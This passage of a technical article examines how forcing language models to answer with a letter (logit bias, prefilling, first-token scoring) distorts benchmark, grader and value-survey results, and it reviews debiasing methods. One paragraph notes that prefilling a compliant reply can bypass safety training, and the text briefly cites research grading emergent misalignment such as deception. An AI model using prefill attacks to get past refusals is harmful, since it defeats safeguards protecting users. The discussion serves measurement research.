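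They also relabelled and reversed the options to test whether each method's answers stayed the same. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the largest models scored 0.27 with the first-token readout and 0.76 with written answers. A third method, which forced the model to write a short JSON object containing one of the listed options, scored 0.74. Constrained answers can therefore be nearly as stable as freely written ones. The JSON may help because its fixed opening leads up to the answer before the model has to choose.

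These studies don't measure how often a model's forced letter contradicts its own text, so they can't show how far the gap between the two has narrowed since "My Answer is C". The gap is smaller in larger models, which suggests that it should shrink as models get better at following instructions. But the first token was still a poor guide for several models tested in 2025, and a reasoning model's first token may belong to its reasoning rather than its answer. The gap therefore has to be measured for each model and prompt.

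### Starting the reply for the model

If a model tends to write "The answer is" before its letter, a developer can prefill that phrase, which means placing it at the start of the model's reply, after the marker that opens its turn. The model continues as if it had written the phrase itself, so the next token is likely to be a letter even without logit bias.

Cappelletti and colleagues tried this with eight models on 14 benchmarks, usually with the phrase "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". Gains in average accuracy ranged from 1.8 points for Ministral-8B to 25.9 points for Gemma-2-9B. On MMLU, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's first tokens that were valid letters rose from 9.5% to 99.3%. The models' probabilities also became a better guide to whether their answers were right. Adding "Please answer only with" and the list of options to the prompt gave smaller and less consistent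 gains.

Gemma-2-9B scored 33.9% on MMLU when Cappelletti and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the start of the reply, and 72.1% when they compared them after the phrase. Greedy decoding with an equal bias on each letter picks the same letters as the first comparison, so forcing an answer at the start would also have scored about 34%. The model was about to write "The" at that position, and the letters' relative probabilities poorly predicted the answer it would have given.

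Prefilling didn't always help. It lowered Gemma-7B's accuracy on Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions, from 77.5% to 64.3%, though average accuracy across ten different prefilled phrases was 70.4%. On MathQA and the harder ARC questions, models often did better when they wrote a full reply, probably because those questions need reasoning. In Ahnert and colleagues' surveys, with the prefix "My answer is", the largest models had an agreement score of only 0.32 when the options changed. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that a generic prefix didn't help on open-ended factual questions, since it contains no information about the answer.

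Prefilling can also hide a refusal, because the same phrase that keeps Gemma from starting its answer with "The" can keep another model from starting with "I can't". Prefilling became known as a way to attack models, and *On the Tip of the Tongue* cites earlier work showing that a few prefilled words of a compliant reply are enough to bypass safety training.

In the example about cars, suppose every reply that starts with "The" continues "answer is". Prefilling "The answer is" would then give "B" 80% of the time, which is much closer to the free replies that choose a letter than the mask's result of 75% "A". But it would hide the 68% of free replies that choose neither letter. The permitted mass α would be close to 1 after the phrase, so a developer who measured it only there would conclude that the model would have chosen a letter anyway. It is safer to measure α before adding the phrase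 as well, and to read some replies written without it.

### Graders that can report a refusal

Discarding a refusal is especially harmful when one model grades another's replies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts. Its graders score each response from 0 to 100 for a particular behaviour, such as deception, or answer "REFUSAL" if the tested model declined to respond.

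Instead of taking the grader's single most likely token, they use the probabilities of its possible first tokens. They add up the probability on all valid numbers and compare it with the probability of a refusal. If the two together come to less than 0.25, they exclude the response from the main analysis. If the refusal has more probability than the numbers, they record a refusal. Otherwise, they record the average of the numbers, weighted by probability. The method would treat these three invented cases differently, although the weighted average of the numbers is 80 in each:

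| Probability on numbers | Probability on "REFUSAL" | Everything else | Recorded result | Result if only numbers are permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | Refusal | 80 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | Excluded | 80 |

The method limits which models can serve as graders. Domingues and colleagues required a grader to return log-probabilities for its first token, represent each score as a single token, and either have no reasoning mode or run with it turned off. The grader also had to return enough of the probabilities to distinguish a refusal from a readable score.

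Several newer OpenAI models did not meet that last requirement. In these tests, models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 returned log-probabilities for at most five tokens, and sometimes only for the refusal token, so Domingues and colleagues couldn't tell a real refusal from a response whose numerical scores were missing from the list. GPT-6 Astra rejected requests for log-probabilities. Because the researchers needed to see the discarded probability, they used GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, even though the newer models might have been good graders.

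Scores were also less reliable for responses where the grader assigned less than half of its probability to numbers. Domingues and colleagues compared the graders' misalignment decisions with human labels on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.74 overall but 0.22 on these responses, and GPT-4.1-mini fell from 0.62 to 0.32. There were only about 20 such responses, and they may have been harder to judge for other reasons. Still, a grader restricted to numbers would return these scores in the same format as its more reliable ones.

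## What decides a forced answer when the model has not settled

In the example about cars, "A" and "B" together hold only 2% of the first token's probability, but sampling under a mask still returns "A" three times out of four. That lead might come from the content of the options, or from a slight tendency to write "A" or to choose whichever option comes first. Such a tendency rarely matters when a model is about to give a clear answer, but otherwise it may account for most of the difference in probability between the permitted tokens.

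### A small habit against a weak preference

Suppose the gap between the logits of "A" and "B" has two parts. One is *c*, the amount by which the model favours the content "Yes" over "No". The other is *h*, the amount by which it favours the letter "A" over "B", whatever they stand for. The prompt lists "A. Yes. B. No.", so the gap is *h* + *c*. If the developer swaps the options to "A. No. B. Yes.", the gap becomes *h* − *c*. Two requests are therefore enough to find both parts:

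$$h = \frac{g_1 + g_2}{2} \qquad\qquad c = \frac{g_1 - g_2}{2}$$

where *g*₁ is the gap in the original order and *g*₂ the gap after the swap.

In the original order, "A" leads by 3 to 1, a log-odds gap of 1.10. Suppose it still leads after the swap, by 1.5 to 1, a gap of 0.41. Then the model's preference for the letter "A", *h*, is 0.75, and its preference for "Yes", *c*, is only 0.35. Greedy decoding returns "A" in both orders, which means "Yes" the first time and "No" the second. The answer reverses whenever *h* is larger than *c* in absolute value. If *c* were 4, the same *h* wouldn't change the answer in either order.

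An equal logit bias on both letters changes neither *h* nor *c*. A low permitted mass doesn't prove that *c* is small, either. But when a model is about to begin a sentence, the letters' logits hardly affect what it writes, so they may carry little information about the answer it would reach. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes small models that picked the first letter shown about 95% of the time, regardless of the options' content. In a check on 60 questions, the four answer letters together had 0.135 of the probability in one model and 0.123 in another, and the most likely tokens were ones that begin prose sentences.

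In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) built 1,000 questions out of random words, so the content could not determine the answer. Each question had four random-word options, one of them marked correct at random, so a model with no answering bias should score about 25%. Five worked examples came before each question, and in most runs the correct option was in the same position in the examples as in the question. All 13 open models averaged at least 40%, and some exceeded 95%, because they followed the pattern in the examples. Several dropped close to 25% when dashes replaced the letters and the models had to write out the option they chose.

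### Position bias and label bias

Position bias is a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list, while label bias is a tendency to pick it because of its letter or word, whatever its content. In an ordinary list "A" is always first, so the *h* in the example mixes the two. Swapping the contents and leaving the letters in place shows that a bias exists, but not which kind.

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) changed the labels to separate label bias from position bias. They measured bias as the spread in a model's success rate across questions whose correct answer was "A", "B", "C" or "D". For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the spread was 5.5 points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that "B" might label the first option and "D" the second. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model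 write out its choice. Most of GPT-3.5's bias was therefore label bias. Other models, including LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B, still showed considerable bias without letters. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order didn't reduce its bias.

These biases can change a benchmark score considerably. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% on MMLU with the answers in their original positions, 68.2% when the correct answer was always "A", and 41.2% when it was always "D".

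The favoured position also differs between models and prompts. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order of the summaries affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons. The model chose the second summary in both orders in 794 of them, and the first in both orders in only one. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models compared science news summaries of similar length. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs when the article came before the summaries, and for 7% when it came after. In seven of the eight combinations of model and layout, the model favoured the summary next to the article.

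Those graders could reason in writing before giving a verdict, so position bias doesn't come only from reading the first token. When they had to name a winner, they reversed their verdicts on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and layout. Zarei and colleagues suggest that graders fall back on position when they find little difference in quality. The data fit that explanation but don't confirm it, because the pairs with reversed verdicts were hardly more alike than the others.

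A swap test needs a baseline if the model's answers vary from run to run. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, asked three closed OpenAI models the same MMLU questions twice with the answer options in one order, and again with the options in other orders. GPT-5.6 Terra changed 6.2% of its answers on a plain repeat and 6.7% after a reordering. Without the repeat, the full 6.7% would have looked like order bias. GPT-6 Luna was the only model for which reordering clearly changed more answers than repeating did (21.0% compared with 16.8%).

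Some biases persist when the options are reordered because they depend on the options' content. A model that favors famous options, for example, can give the same biased answer in every order. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) paired correct answers with three more famous wrong ones, measuring fame by Wikipedia page views. On one set of questions, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose one of the two most famous options 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

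### Forcing a verdict from a grader

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, measured how much a forced answer adds to position bias when a model decides which of two responses is better. They tested five open models: Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini. The responses came from JudgeBench (620 pairs on mostly technical questions) and LLMBar (419 shorter pairs that test instruction-following). Each model judged every pair in both orders. The prompt ended "Answer with exactly one character", and the permitted characters were X and Y, A and B, or 1 and 2.

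They obtained each verdict in two ways. The forced read takes whichever of the two permitted characters has the higher logit at the first position, even if other tokens rank above both, and so matches greedy decoding under a mask. For the generated answer, the model writes up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 on a second attempt, and a program searches the text for an explicit decision such as "the answer is X".

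The two methods differed most on pairs where the grader wouldn't have opened with a verdict in both orders. There were 924 of these, counting a pair separately for each model and set of characters. After a swap, the forced read reversed on 829 of them (89.7%) and the generated answer on 439 (47.5%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 36.5 to 46.7 percentage points.

With two responses and no ties, a reversal means the grader chose the same position both times. It chose the first position in 827 of the forced read's 829 reversals, so the forced verdict on these pairs mostly reflected which response came first.

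### Why accuracy hardly changed

The choice of method affected accuracy much less. The two methods' accuracy differed by less than a point in seven of the ten combinations of model, benchmark and characters. The largest difference was 6.7 points.

Both results can hold because accuracy is averaged over the two orders. Suppose one response in a pair is better. A grader that always picks the first response is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50%. A grader that picks at random also scores 50% on average, but it reverses its verdict on about half the pairs, while the first grader reverses on all of them. The observed reversal rates of 47.5% and 89.7% are close to those two patterns, and both methods were near chance on the pairs that separated them. Letting these models write seems to have removed most of their bias toward the first position without giving them sound judgement.

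A developer who needs an average score over both orders may therefore lose little by using the forced read. Someone using it to measure position bias would greatly overstate the bias in the model's written verdicts. The accuracy result also does not apply when a developer shows each pair in only one order. A bias toward the first position would then raise the score if the better response usually came first and lower it if the better response usually came second.

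The evidence on reversals comes only from Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Phi-3.5-mini supplied only 18 pairs without an opening verdict and Llama-3.1-8B only one, too few to analyse. Qwen3-8B may also be an unusually biased grader. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first response's share of wins was from one half. Qwen3-8B had the largest deviation of the models tested, at 0.192, compared with 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Villuri and colleagues also turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode and asked for a single character, so their results don't show how a grader behaves when it can reason first.

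Older work found a similar pattern in other model families. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, shuffled the options of MMLU questions for four chat models. For Gemma-7B and both Llama 2 models, the forced answers varied more between orders than the written answers did. For Mistral-7B, whose first token usually matched its text, the two varied equally. This comparison is between whole models, so it can't tie the instability to particular questions as the Qwen3 experiment does. Refusals can also make written answers look stable. Llama2-7B refused the whole "moral scenarios" category, which counted as no bias.

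### The compliance rate

Villuri and colleagues recommend publishing a compliance rate alongside any measure of position bias. The compliance rate is the share of pairs for which the grader's most likely first token is a permitted verdict in both orders. Computing it requires one forward pass per prompt and no knowledge of the correct answers.

Compliance shows only whether greedy decoding would have produced a permitted token without the constraint, so it doesn't depend on the permitted mass, α, alone. If "X" and "Y" each have probability 0.30 and "The" has 0.40, α is 0.60, but greedy decoding would choose "The". If "X" has 0.35, "Y" has 0.05 and no other token exceeds 0.10, α is only 0.40, but greedy decoding would choose "X".

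The table gives results for some of the combinations. The last column uses the first token if that token is a verdict, and a generated answer otherwise.

| Grader and benchmark | Characters | Compliance | Reversals, forced read | Reversals, generating where needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, LLMBar | X/Y | 100% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JudgeBench | X/Y | 99.8% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, JudgeBench | X/Y | 88.5% | 65.8% | 59.4% |
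| Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench | 1/2 | 67.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench | X/Y | 50.6% | 73.1% | 51.1% |

Qwen3-8B's compliance rate doubles from one benchmark to the other, and changing only the two label characters moves it by 17 points, so a developer can't rely on a rate measured in someone else's test. A high compliance rate also doesn't make a grader fair. Llama-3.1-8B almost always opened with a verdict but still reversed it on 58% of pairs. Switching Qwen3-8B's labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised both its compliance and its reversals.

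Generating only where needed cut the number of written answers by 85.5% overall, from 11,596 to 1,678. The results can differ from those of generating every time, because a grader's answer can open with one verdict and end with the other. In a sample of 300 compliant pairs per model, this happened in 5.5% of the readable answers from Qwen3-4B, 5.4% from Phi-3.5-mini, 2.8% from Qwen3-8B and none from Llama-3.1-8B. Phi-3.5-mini had a compliance rate of 97%, so a high rate doesn't rule out this error.

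### Averaging over orders

The simplest correction is to ask the question with the options in several orders and average each option's probability. In the example about cars, "Yes" gets 0.75 when it is "A" and 0.40 when it is "B", so its average is 0.575. Averaging largely cancels the model's preference for "A" and leaves its slight lean towards "Yes".

Four options have 24 possible orders, but Zheng and colleagues use only the four rotations (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC), which put every option under every letter once. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* sums each option's log-probabilities over the rotations instead of averaging its probabilities. If the model's preference for certain letters adds a fixed amount to each letter's logit, it adds the same total to every option and cancels exactly.

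Either way, the cost grows with the number of options. A ten-option question needs ten requests.

### Removing a prior over letters

To save requests, Zheng and colleagues developed PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It measures the habit on a few questions and removes it from the rest. The program takes a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and asks each one in every rotation. For each letter *i*, it averages the log-probability over the *n* rotations and converts the averages back into probabilities:

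$$\text{prior}_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \ln p_{i,r}\right)$$

Each letter has labelled every option once, so the content contributes equally to each letter's average. Any differences between the averages therefore reflect the model's prior preference for each letter. The program averages these priors over the sample, asks every other question once, and divides each letter's probability by its prior.

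The two orders in the example give a prior of 0.68 for "A" and 0.32 for "B", or odds of 2.1 to 1. Dividing the original odds of 3 to 1 by 2.1 leaves "Yes" ahead by 1.4 to 1. Dividing the odds after the swap, 1.5 to 1, by 2.1 puts "B" ahead by 1.4 to 1. "B" is "Yes" after the swap, so both orders now give the same answer.

Dividing a probability by a prior is the same as subtracting the prior's logarithm from the logit:

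$$z_i' = z_i - \ln(\text{prior}_i)$$

This is a logit bias with a different value for each letter. In the example, it adds 0.39 to "A" and 1.14 to "B". Only the difference of 0.75 affects the choice, so a developer could get the same result by forcing the letters with biases of 30 on "A" and 30.75 on "B", if the software accepts decimals without rounding them. PriDe uses the unequal bias to offset the model's habit of favoring one letter, so it works only as well as its estimate of that habit.

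The estimate assumes that the model's view of each option doesn't depend on the order, that the habit doesn't depend on which option a letter labels, and that the habit is similar from question to question. Zheng and colleagues found that priors carried over reasonably well between subjects, though accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different. PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, as expected from the arithmetic of *h* and *c*.

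Rotation can't correct a bias between the words "Yes" and "No", because neither word can label the opposite answer. *RBCorr* handles this case with a calibration set of about 100 questions, half with the correct answer "Yes" and half with "No". One dataset, for example, asks whether an iguana basks in the sun and whether a trolley does. The method averages each answer's log-probability over the set and subtracts that average from the answer's score on questions outside the set, which is also an unequal logit bias.

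On simple reading-comprehension questions, the correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 59.0% to 87.9%. On four-option MMLU questions, its effect on the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 0.3. Corrections also transferred poorly between settings. Those calculated for a different dataset kept at least 80% of the benefit in 22% of cases, and those calculated for a different model or prompt did so in only 10%. These transfer results are less encouraging than PriDe's, but the test was stricter and covered more kinds of question.

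*RBCorr* needs the correct answers to balance the calibration set, so it doesn't suit questions of opinion. If a model had good reasons to answer "No" to most of the questions in the set, subtracting the averages would correct for those reasons as if they were a bias.

### What each correction removes and misses

A single bias score can hide how a correction works. Ok and colleagues examine a common one, the standard deviation of how often a model picks each letter. If every option appears under every letter equally often, this score is exactly the product of two quantities:

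$$\text{bias score} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes when the options are reordered. The positional skew is how unevenly the answers to those questions fall across the letters. Questions with a stable answer don't contribute to the score, because their chosen option appears equally often under each letter.

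Suppose two models each answer 100 two-option questions in both orders. On 40 questions, the first model picks the same letter in both orders, and so chooses a different option each time. It picks "A" on 30 of these and "B" on 10. The second model does this on 20 questions and picks "A" on all of them. Both models pick "A" 60% of the time and have a bias score of 0.10. The first has a flip rate of 0.40 and a skew of 0.25, and the second has a flip rate of 0.20 and a skew of 0.50. The order affects twice as many of the first model's answers as the second's, although their bias scores are equal.

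Ok and colleagues tested corrections on 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. One was PriDe. Another, the reversal product, asks each question in a given order and in reverse, then multiplies each option's two probabilities. On questions with at least three options, the averages were:

| Correction | Accuracy range as the correct answer moves between letters | Pairs of models whose ranking depends on the order | Change in accuracy | Change in questions with the same wrong answer in every order |
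|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Reversal product | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe mainly reduced the skew. It left the flip rate almost unchanged, because it applies one average prior to every question and does not force the model to choose the same answer when the options are reordered. It stopped 3.5% of all questions from flipping but caused another 2.7% to start flipping. PriDe can therefore spread errors more evenly over the letters, but it is unlikely to make individual answers much more stable.

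The reversal product removed about a third of the flips and reduced the skew less than it reduced the flip rate. Reversing four options swaps "A" with "D" and "B" with "C", which cancels a steady preference for earlier letters but not a preference for the two outer letters over the two inner ones, because an outer option stays outside. When Ok and colleagues added artificial preferences of both kinds to the models' logits, the reversal product removed the first completely and left nearly all of the second. PriDe largely removed both.

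The last column shows a risk of aiming for stability. When the reversal product resolved a flip, it settled on a wrong answer about two times in five. Nine out of ten of these newly stable wrong answers were already the option the model had chosen most often across the orders.

### Whether a correction can recover a preference that was never formed

These corrections can reveal a weak preference that a habit was hiding, as with the lean towards "Yes" in the example, but they can't add anything to *c*. If the model's logits contain no information about the options' content, averaging over both orders or dividing by an accurate prior gives 50–50. Greedy decoding will still return an answer, but estimation error or rounding will decide it. A majority vote over a fixed set of orders would have a flip rate of zero by construction, even if every vote were random.

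*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that always picking "A" is a way for models such as GPT-4o to express indifference when the prompt demands a choice, so averaging over both orders of the options correctly gives 50–50. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) object in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that the average can't distinguish a model that is balanced between two options from one that hasn't engaged with them. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 draws in each order, which averages to exactly 50–50. It was locked to a letter in this way on 61% of the dilemmas through Anthropic's subscription client, 39% through the API, and 22% with reasoning turned on.

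The falling rate suggests that not every lock reflects settled indifference, though the first drop came from changing the client, without any reasoning. Won and colleagues also don't treat the choices made with reasoning as the model's true values. A model might form a preference while it reasons, in which case it had none when it was forced to answer with a letter. What a reported preference means in a value survey therefore depends on whether the model already held it or formed it while reasoning.

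A developer can test whether the model has a stable choice by recording the forced answers separately for each option order and, where they reverse, letting the model write its answer several times in each order. If the written answers agree across runs and orders, the model can reach a stable choice that the forced answer didn't capture. If they keep changing, reweighting the option letters won't produce a stable choice. One written answer per order isn't enough to tell, because two random picks between two options also agree half the time.

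## Forced choices in measuring values and preferences

Because surveys of opinion have no answer key, a researcher can easily mistake an effect of forcing for one of the model's values.

Researchers force the choice through the prompt, the decoder or the scoring. Scoring that compares only the option letters gives each option the same share of probability as adding an equal, very large logit bias to every letter, so those findings apply directly to logit bias. Findings from prompts apply less well, because an instruction changes the logits and the model may not follow it.

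### Opinions as rescaled probabilities

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) forced answers by scoring only the option letters. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and read the log-probabilities of the letters at the first position of the answer. They converted these to probabilities, set aside the letter for "Refused", and rescaled the rest to sum to one. They then compared this "opinion distribution" with the answers of the American public and of 60 demographic groups.

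On most topics, the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. One model, text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. That figure is a share of the probability on the listed answers, so it doesn't show how often the model would have offered an opinion of Biden unprompted. Santurkar and colleagues claim only that the models reflect the opinions of the people involved in making them, not that the models hold opinions themselves.

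They reported refusals separately, as the probability of the "Refused" letter divided by the total probability of all the answer letters. This counts a model that picks "Refused" but misses one that starts a sentence explaining why it won't answer. If the opinion letters have a combined probability of 0.01, "Refused" has 0.01, and the openings of such sentences have 0.98, the reported refusal rate is 50%, although nearly every written reply would be a refusal.

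OpenAI's service listed only up to 100 of the most likely tokens, and AI21's only up to 10, so some answer letters were missing. Santurkar and colleagues gave each missing letter either the probability of the least likely listed token or the total probability of all unlisted tokens, whichever was smaller. The letter's true probability can't be higher than either.

This bound does little harm when the letters have most of the probability, but it can create a false spread of opinion when they have little. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.0008, the other three letters are missing from the list, the last listed token has 0.0004, and the unlisted tokens have 0.03 in total. The bound gives each missing letter 0.0004. After rescaling, "A" has 40% and the others have 20% each, even if the true share of "A" is close to 100%. The logit-bias workaround for unlisted options avoids this problem if the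 service adds the bias before calculating its probabilities.

### From pairwise choices to a utility scale

*Utility Engineering* used the prompt to force a choice. It asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing from a set of 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot", and ended each question with an instruction to respond with only "A" or "B". The researchers asked every question with the outcomes in both orders and usually sampled each prompt ten times at temperature 1.

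They then fitted the resulting shares to a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A share of 50% means that the two means are equal, 75% puts them 0.67 standard deviations apart, and 90% puts them 1.28 apart. The program looks for the means and variances that best reproduce all the shares at once. If they also predict choices it hasn't seen, the forced answers fit together on a single scale.

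Utility functions fitted the choices of larger models better. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle. *Utility Engineering* concludes that value systems emerge as models grow.

The fit uses only the shares of "A" and "B", so it can't show whether a model would have chosen either without the instruction. This affects what the paper means by completeness. In decision theory, an agent's preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, it prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Utility Engineering* allows that an agent might leave some pairs undecided, but it measures completeness by how decisively and consistently a model chooses when told to. Buchanan and Foster instead use the permitted mass as their "completeness index". A model that would nearly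 always decline, but picks "A" firmly when forced, looks complete by *Utility Engineering*'s measure and incomplete by theirs.

The same procedure would work with a logit bias. A researcher could replace the ten samples with the rescaled probabilities of the two letters and use the same formula to calculate utilities.

There is some evidence that leaving out an option for indifference matters. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* don't replicate when a model can say that it is indifferent. They also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, again forcing the answers through the prompt. Reversing the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of the option's text, often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries.

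### Wording that demands an answer

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about forcing language models to state opinions. They studied the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 propositions and four possible answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral choice. They found 12 earlier papers that had given the quiz to language models, and ten of them used prompts meant to force an answer.

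One study tested ten models, first with the options alone and then with four increasingly forceful demands. The mildest demand was to answer only with the label of an option. The strongest said that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model did not comply. An answer was valid if it picked exactly one option.

| Models | Valid answers without a demand | Valid answers with a demand |
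|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% with every wording |
| Llama 2, three sizes | 6.5% to 45.2% | Complied with plain instructions, stopped when the prompt mentioned consequences |
| GPT-3.5, two versions | None or one of 62 | At least 80.6% |
| GPT-4, two versions | None | Few or none |

In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 stressed that the model couldn't hold an opinion. Only six were outright refusals, while 63 gave arguments on both sides and 22 gave arguments for one side. Replacing these answers with "A" or "B" would have hidden a lot of content.

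These models are long out of date, so the rates don't describe current ones, but the contrast with logit bias still holds. GPT-4 resisted every demand to pick an option, so anyone who read its replies could see that the quiz didn't suit it. With a bias of 100 on the four labels, it would have answered all 62 propositions and received a position on the compass like any other model.

Röttger and colleagues next removed the options and asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B v0.1 for prose, such as a blog post giving an opinion on the proposition. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any proposition. This suggests that the list of options encouraged agreement, though asking for an opinion piece may also encourage criticism.

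The written answers were also partly forced, because the prompt told the model to take a clear stance. Across ten versions of that prompt, GPT-3.5 took both sides on 13 propositions and Mistral did so on 10. The experiment shows that the format changed the answers, but not that the written answers were closer to a settled view.

### Letting the model stay neutral

Mahajan and colleagues compared 24 models' stated values with their choices in concrete situations. They also varied the answer options, using the prompt to force a choice in some runs but not in others.

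For the stated preferences, the researchers paired 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and asked which should take priority when the two conflict. For the revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system has to choose between two actions that serve different values. The forced version offered only the two options, while the expanded version added "Equal Preference" and "Depends". GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies, and the researchers ranked the 16 values using only the decisive ones, leaving out every neutral reply.

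With the expanded menu, models answered between 48.2% and 100% of the stated-preference questions neutrally. In the dilemmas, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models still mostly picked a side, while the 8-billion-parameter Mistral 3 models almost always gave neutral answers.

The agreement between the two rankings depended on where the researchers allowed neutral answers. They measured it with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones:

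| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise to filtering. When a model can answer "Depends", it picks a side only in comparisons where it has a firm ranking, and these choices predict its behaviour better. Forcing an answer to every comparison mixes in those the model would have left open.

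The collapse in the last row is harder to interpret. Each model faced 1,200 questions about values. If it answered 95% of them neutrally, only 60 decisive answers remained, and each value appeared in seven or eight of those. Neutral answers also left fewer usable dilemmas. A correlation near zero could then mean that too little data remained to rank the values, not that the model's choices conflicted with what it said. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, and they call the measure unreliable when neutral answers are common. They recommend modelling neutral answers instead of discarding them.

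The answer options also affected whether more capable models appeared more consistent. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, the two rankings agreed more closely for more capable models when only the questions about values allowed neutral answers (a rank correlation of 0.58). There was no significant relationship when both parts required a choice. Even the positive result wasn't significant with an ordinary linear correlation, so it is weak evidence that consistency improves with capability.

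In a final experiment, the researchers put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions and told it to follow that ranking in the dilemmas. Agreement improved modestly for a few models and fell for many, including the Claude models. Rankings from abstract questions therefore steered choices poorly, even when they came from the more selective menu.

A logit bias can restrict the model to "A" and "B" even when the prompt lists all four answers. This study didn't test that combination, and the model's answer may differ from the one it would give if the prompt never mentioned the neutral options.

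Neutral replies can stay in the data even when a researcher wants a single score. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, collected 88,110 responses from 11 models, mostly in free text, and sorted them into agreement, disagreement and neutrality. Their score for each side of politics is

$$\frac{\text{agree} - \text{disagree}}{\text{agree} + \text{disagree} + \text{neutral}}$$

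Suppose a model agrees in 10 replies, disagrees in 5 and stays neutral in 85. This score is 0.05, which indicates almost no leaning. Dropping the neutral replies would leave 67% agreement, which looks like a clear opinion. *Alignment Revisited*, which forces a choice through the prompt, likewise counts a neutral reply as support for neither principle. A logit mask that allows only the two principles as answers prevents neutral replies, so they can't be counted.

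### Do forced preferences hold together?

The orderly utilities in *Utility Engineering* might still show that forced answers reflect real values, but Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that it is too easy to fit a utility scale to a fixed set of choices. They think the better test is whether the values extend to new cases. For example, a model that prefers one outcome to another should also prefer an improved version of the first outcome to the second.

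They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. An outcome about a recession, for example, could range from a severe slump to a mild one. After human checks and an audit by GPT-5.5, they kept 100 of these sets. They compared every version with 30 fixed outcomes, asking about each pair 10 times in each order. They forced the choice through the prompt, except for one model without instruction training, where they scored the options by log-probability.

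Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed outcome gives a curve of seven win rates, which should never fall as the versions improve. On average over 16 model configurations, 59.5% of curves passed this test. The pass rate ranged from 10.1% for the model without instruction training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The models often failed to keep the versions in order when comparing them with a fixed outcome, even though they chose the better version 97.3% of the time on average when comparing two from the same ladder directly.

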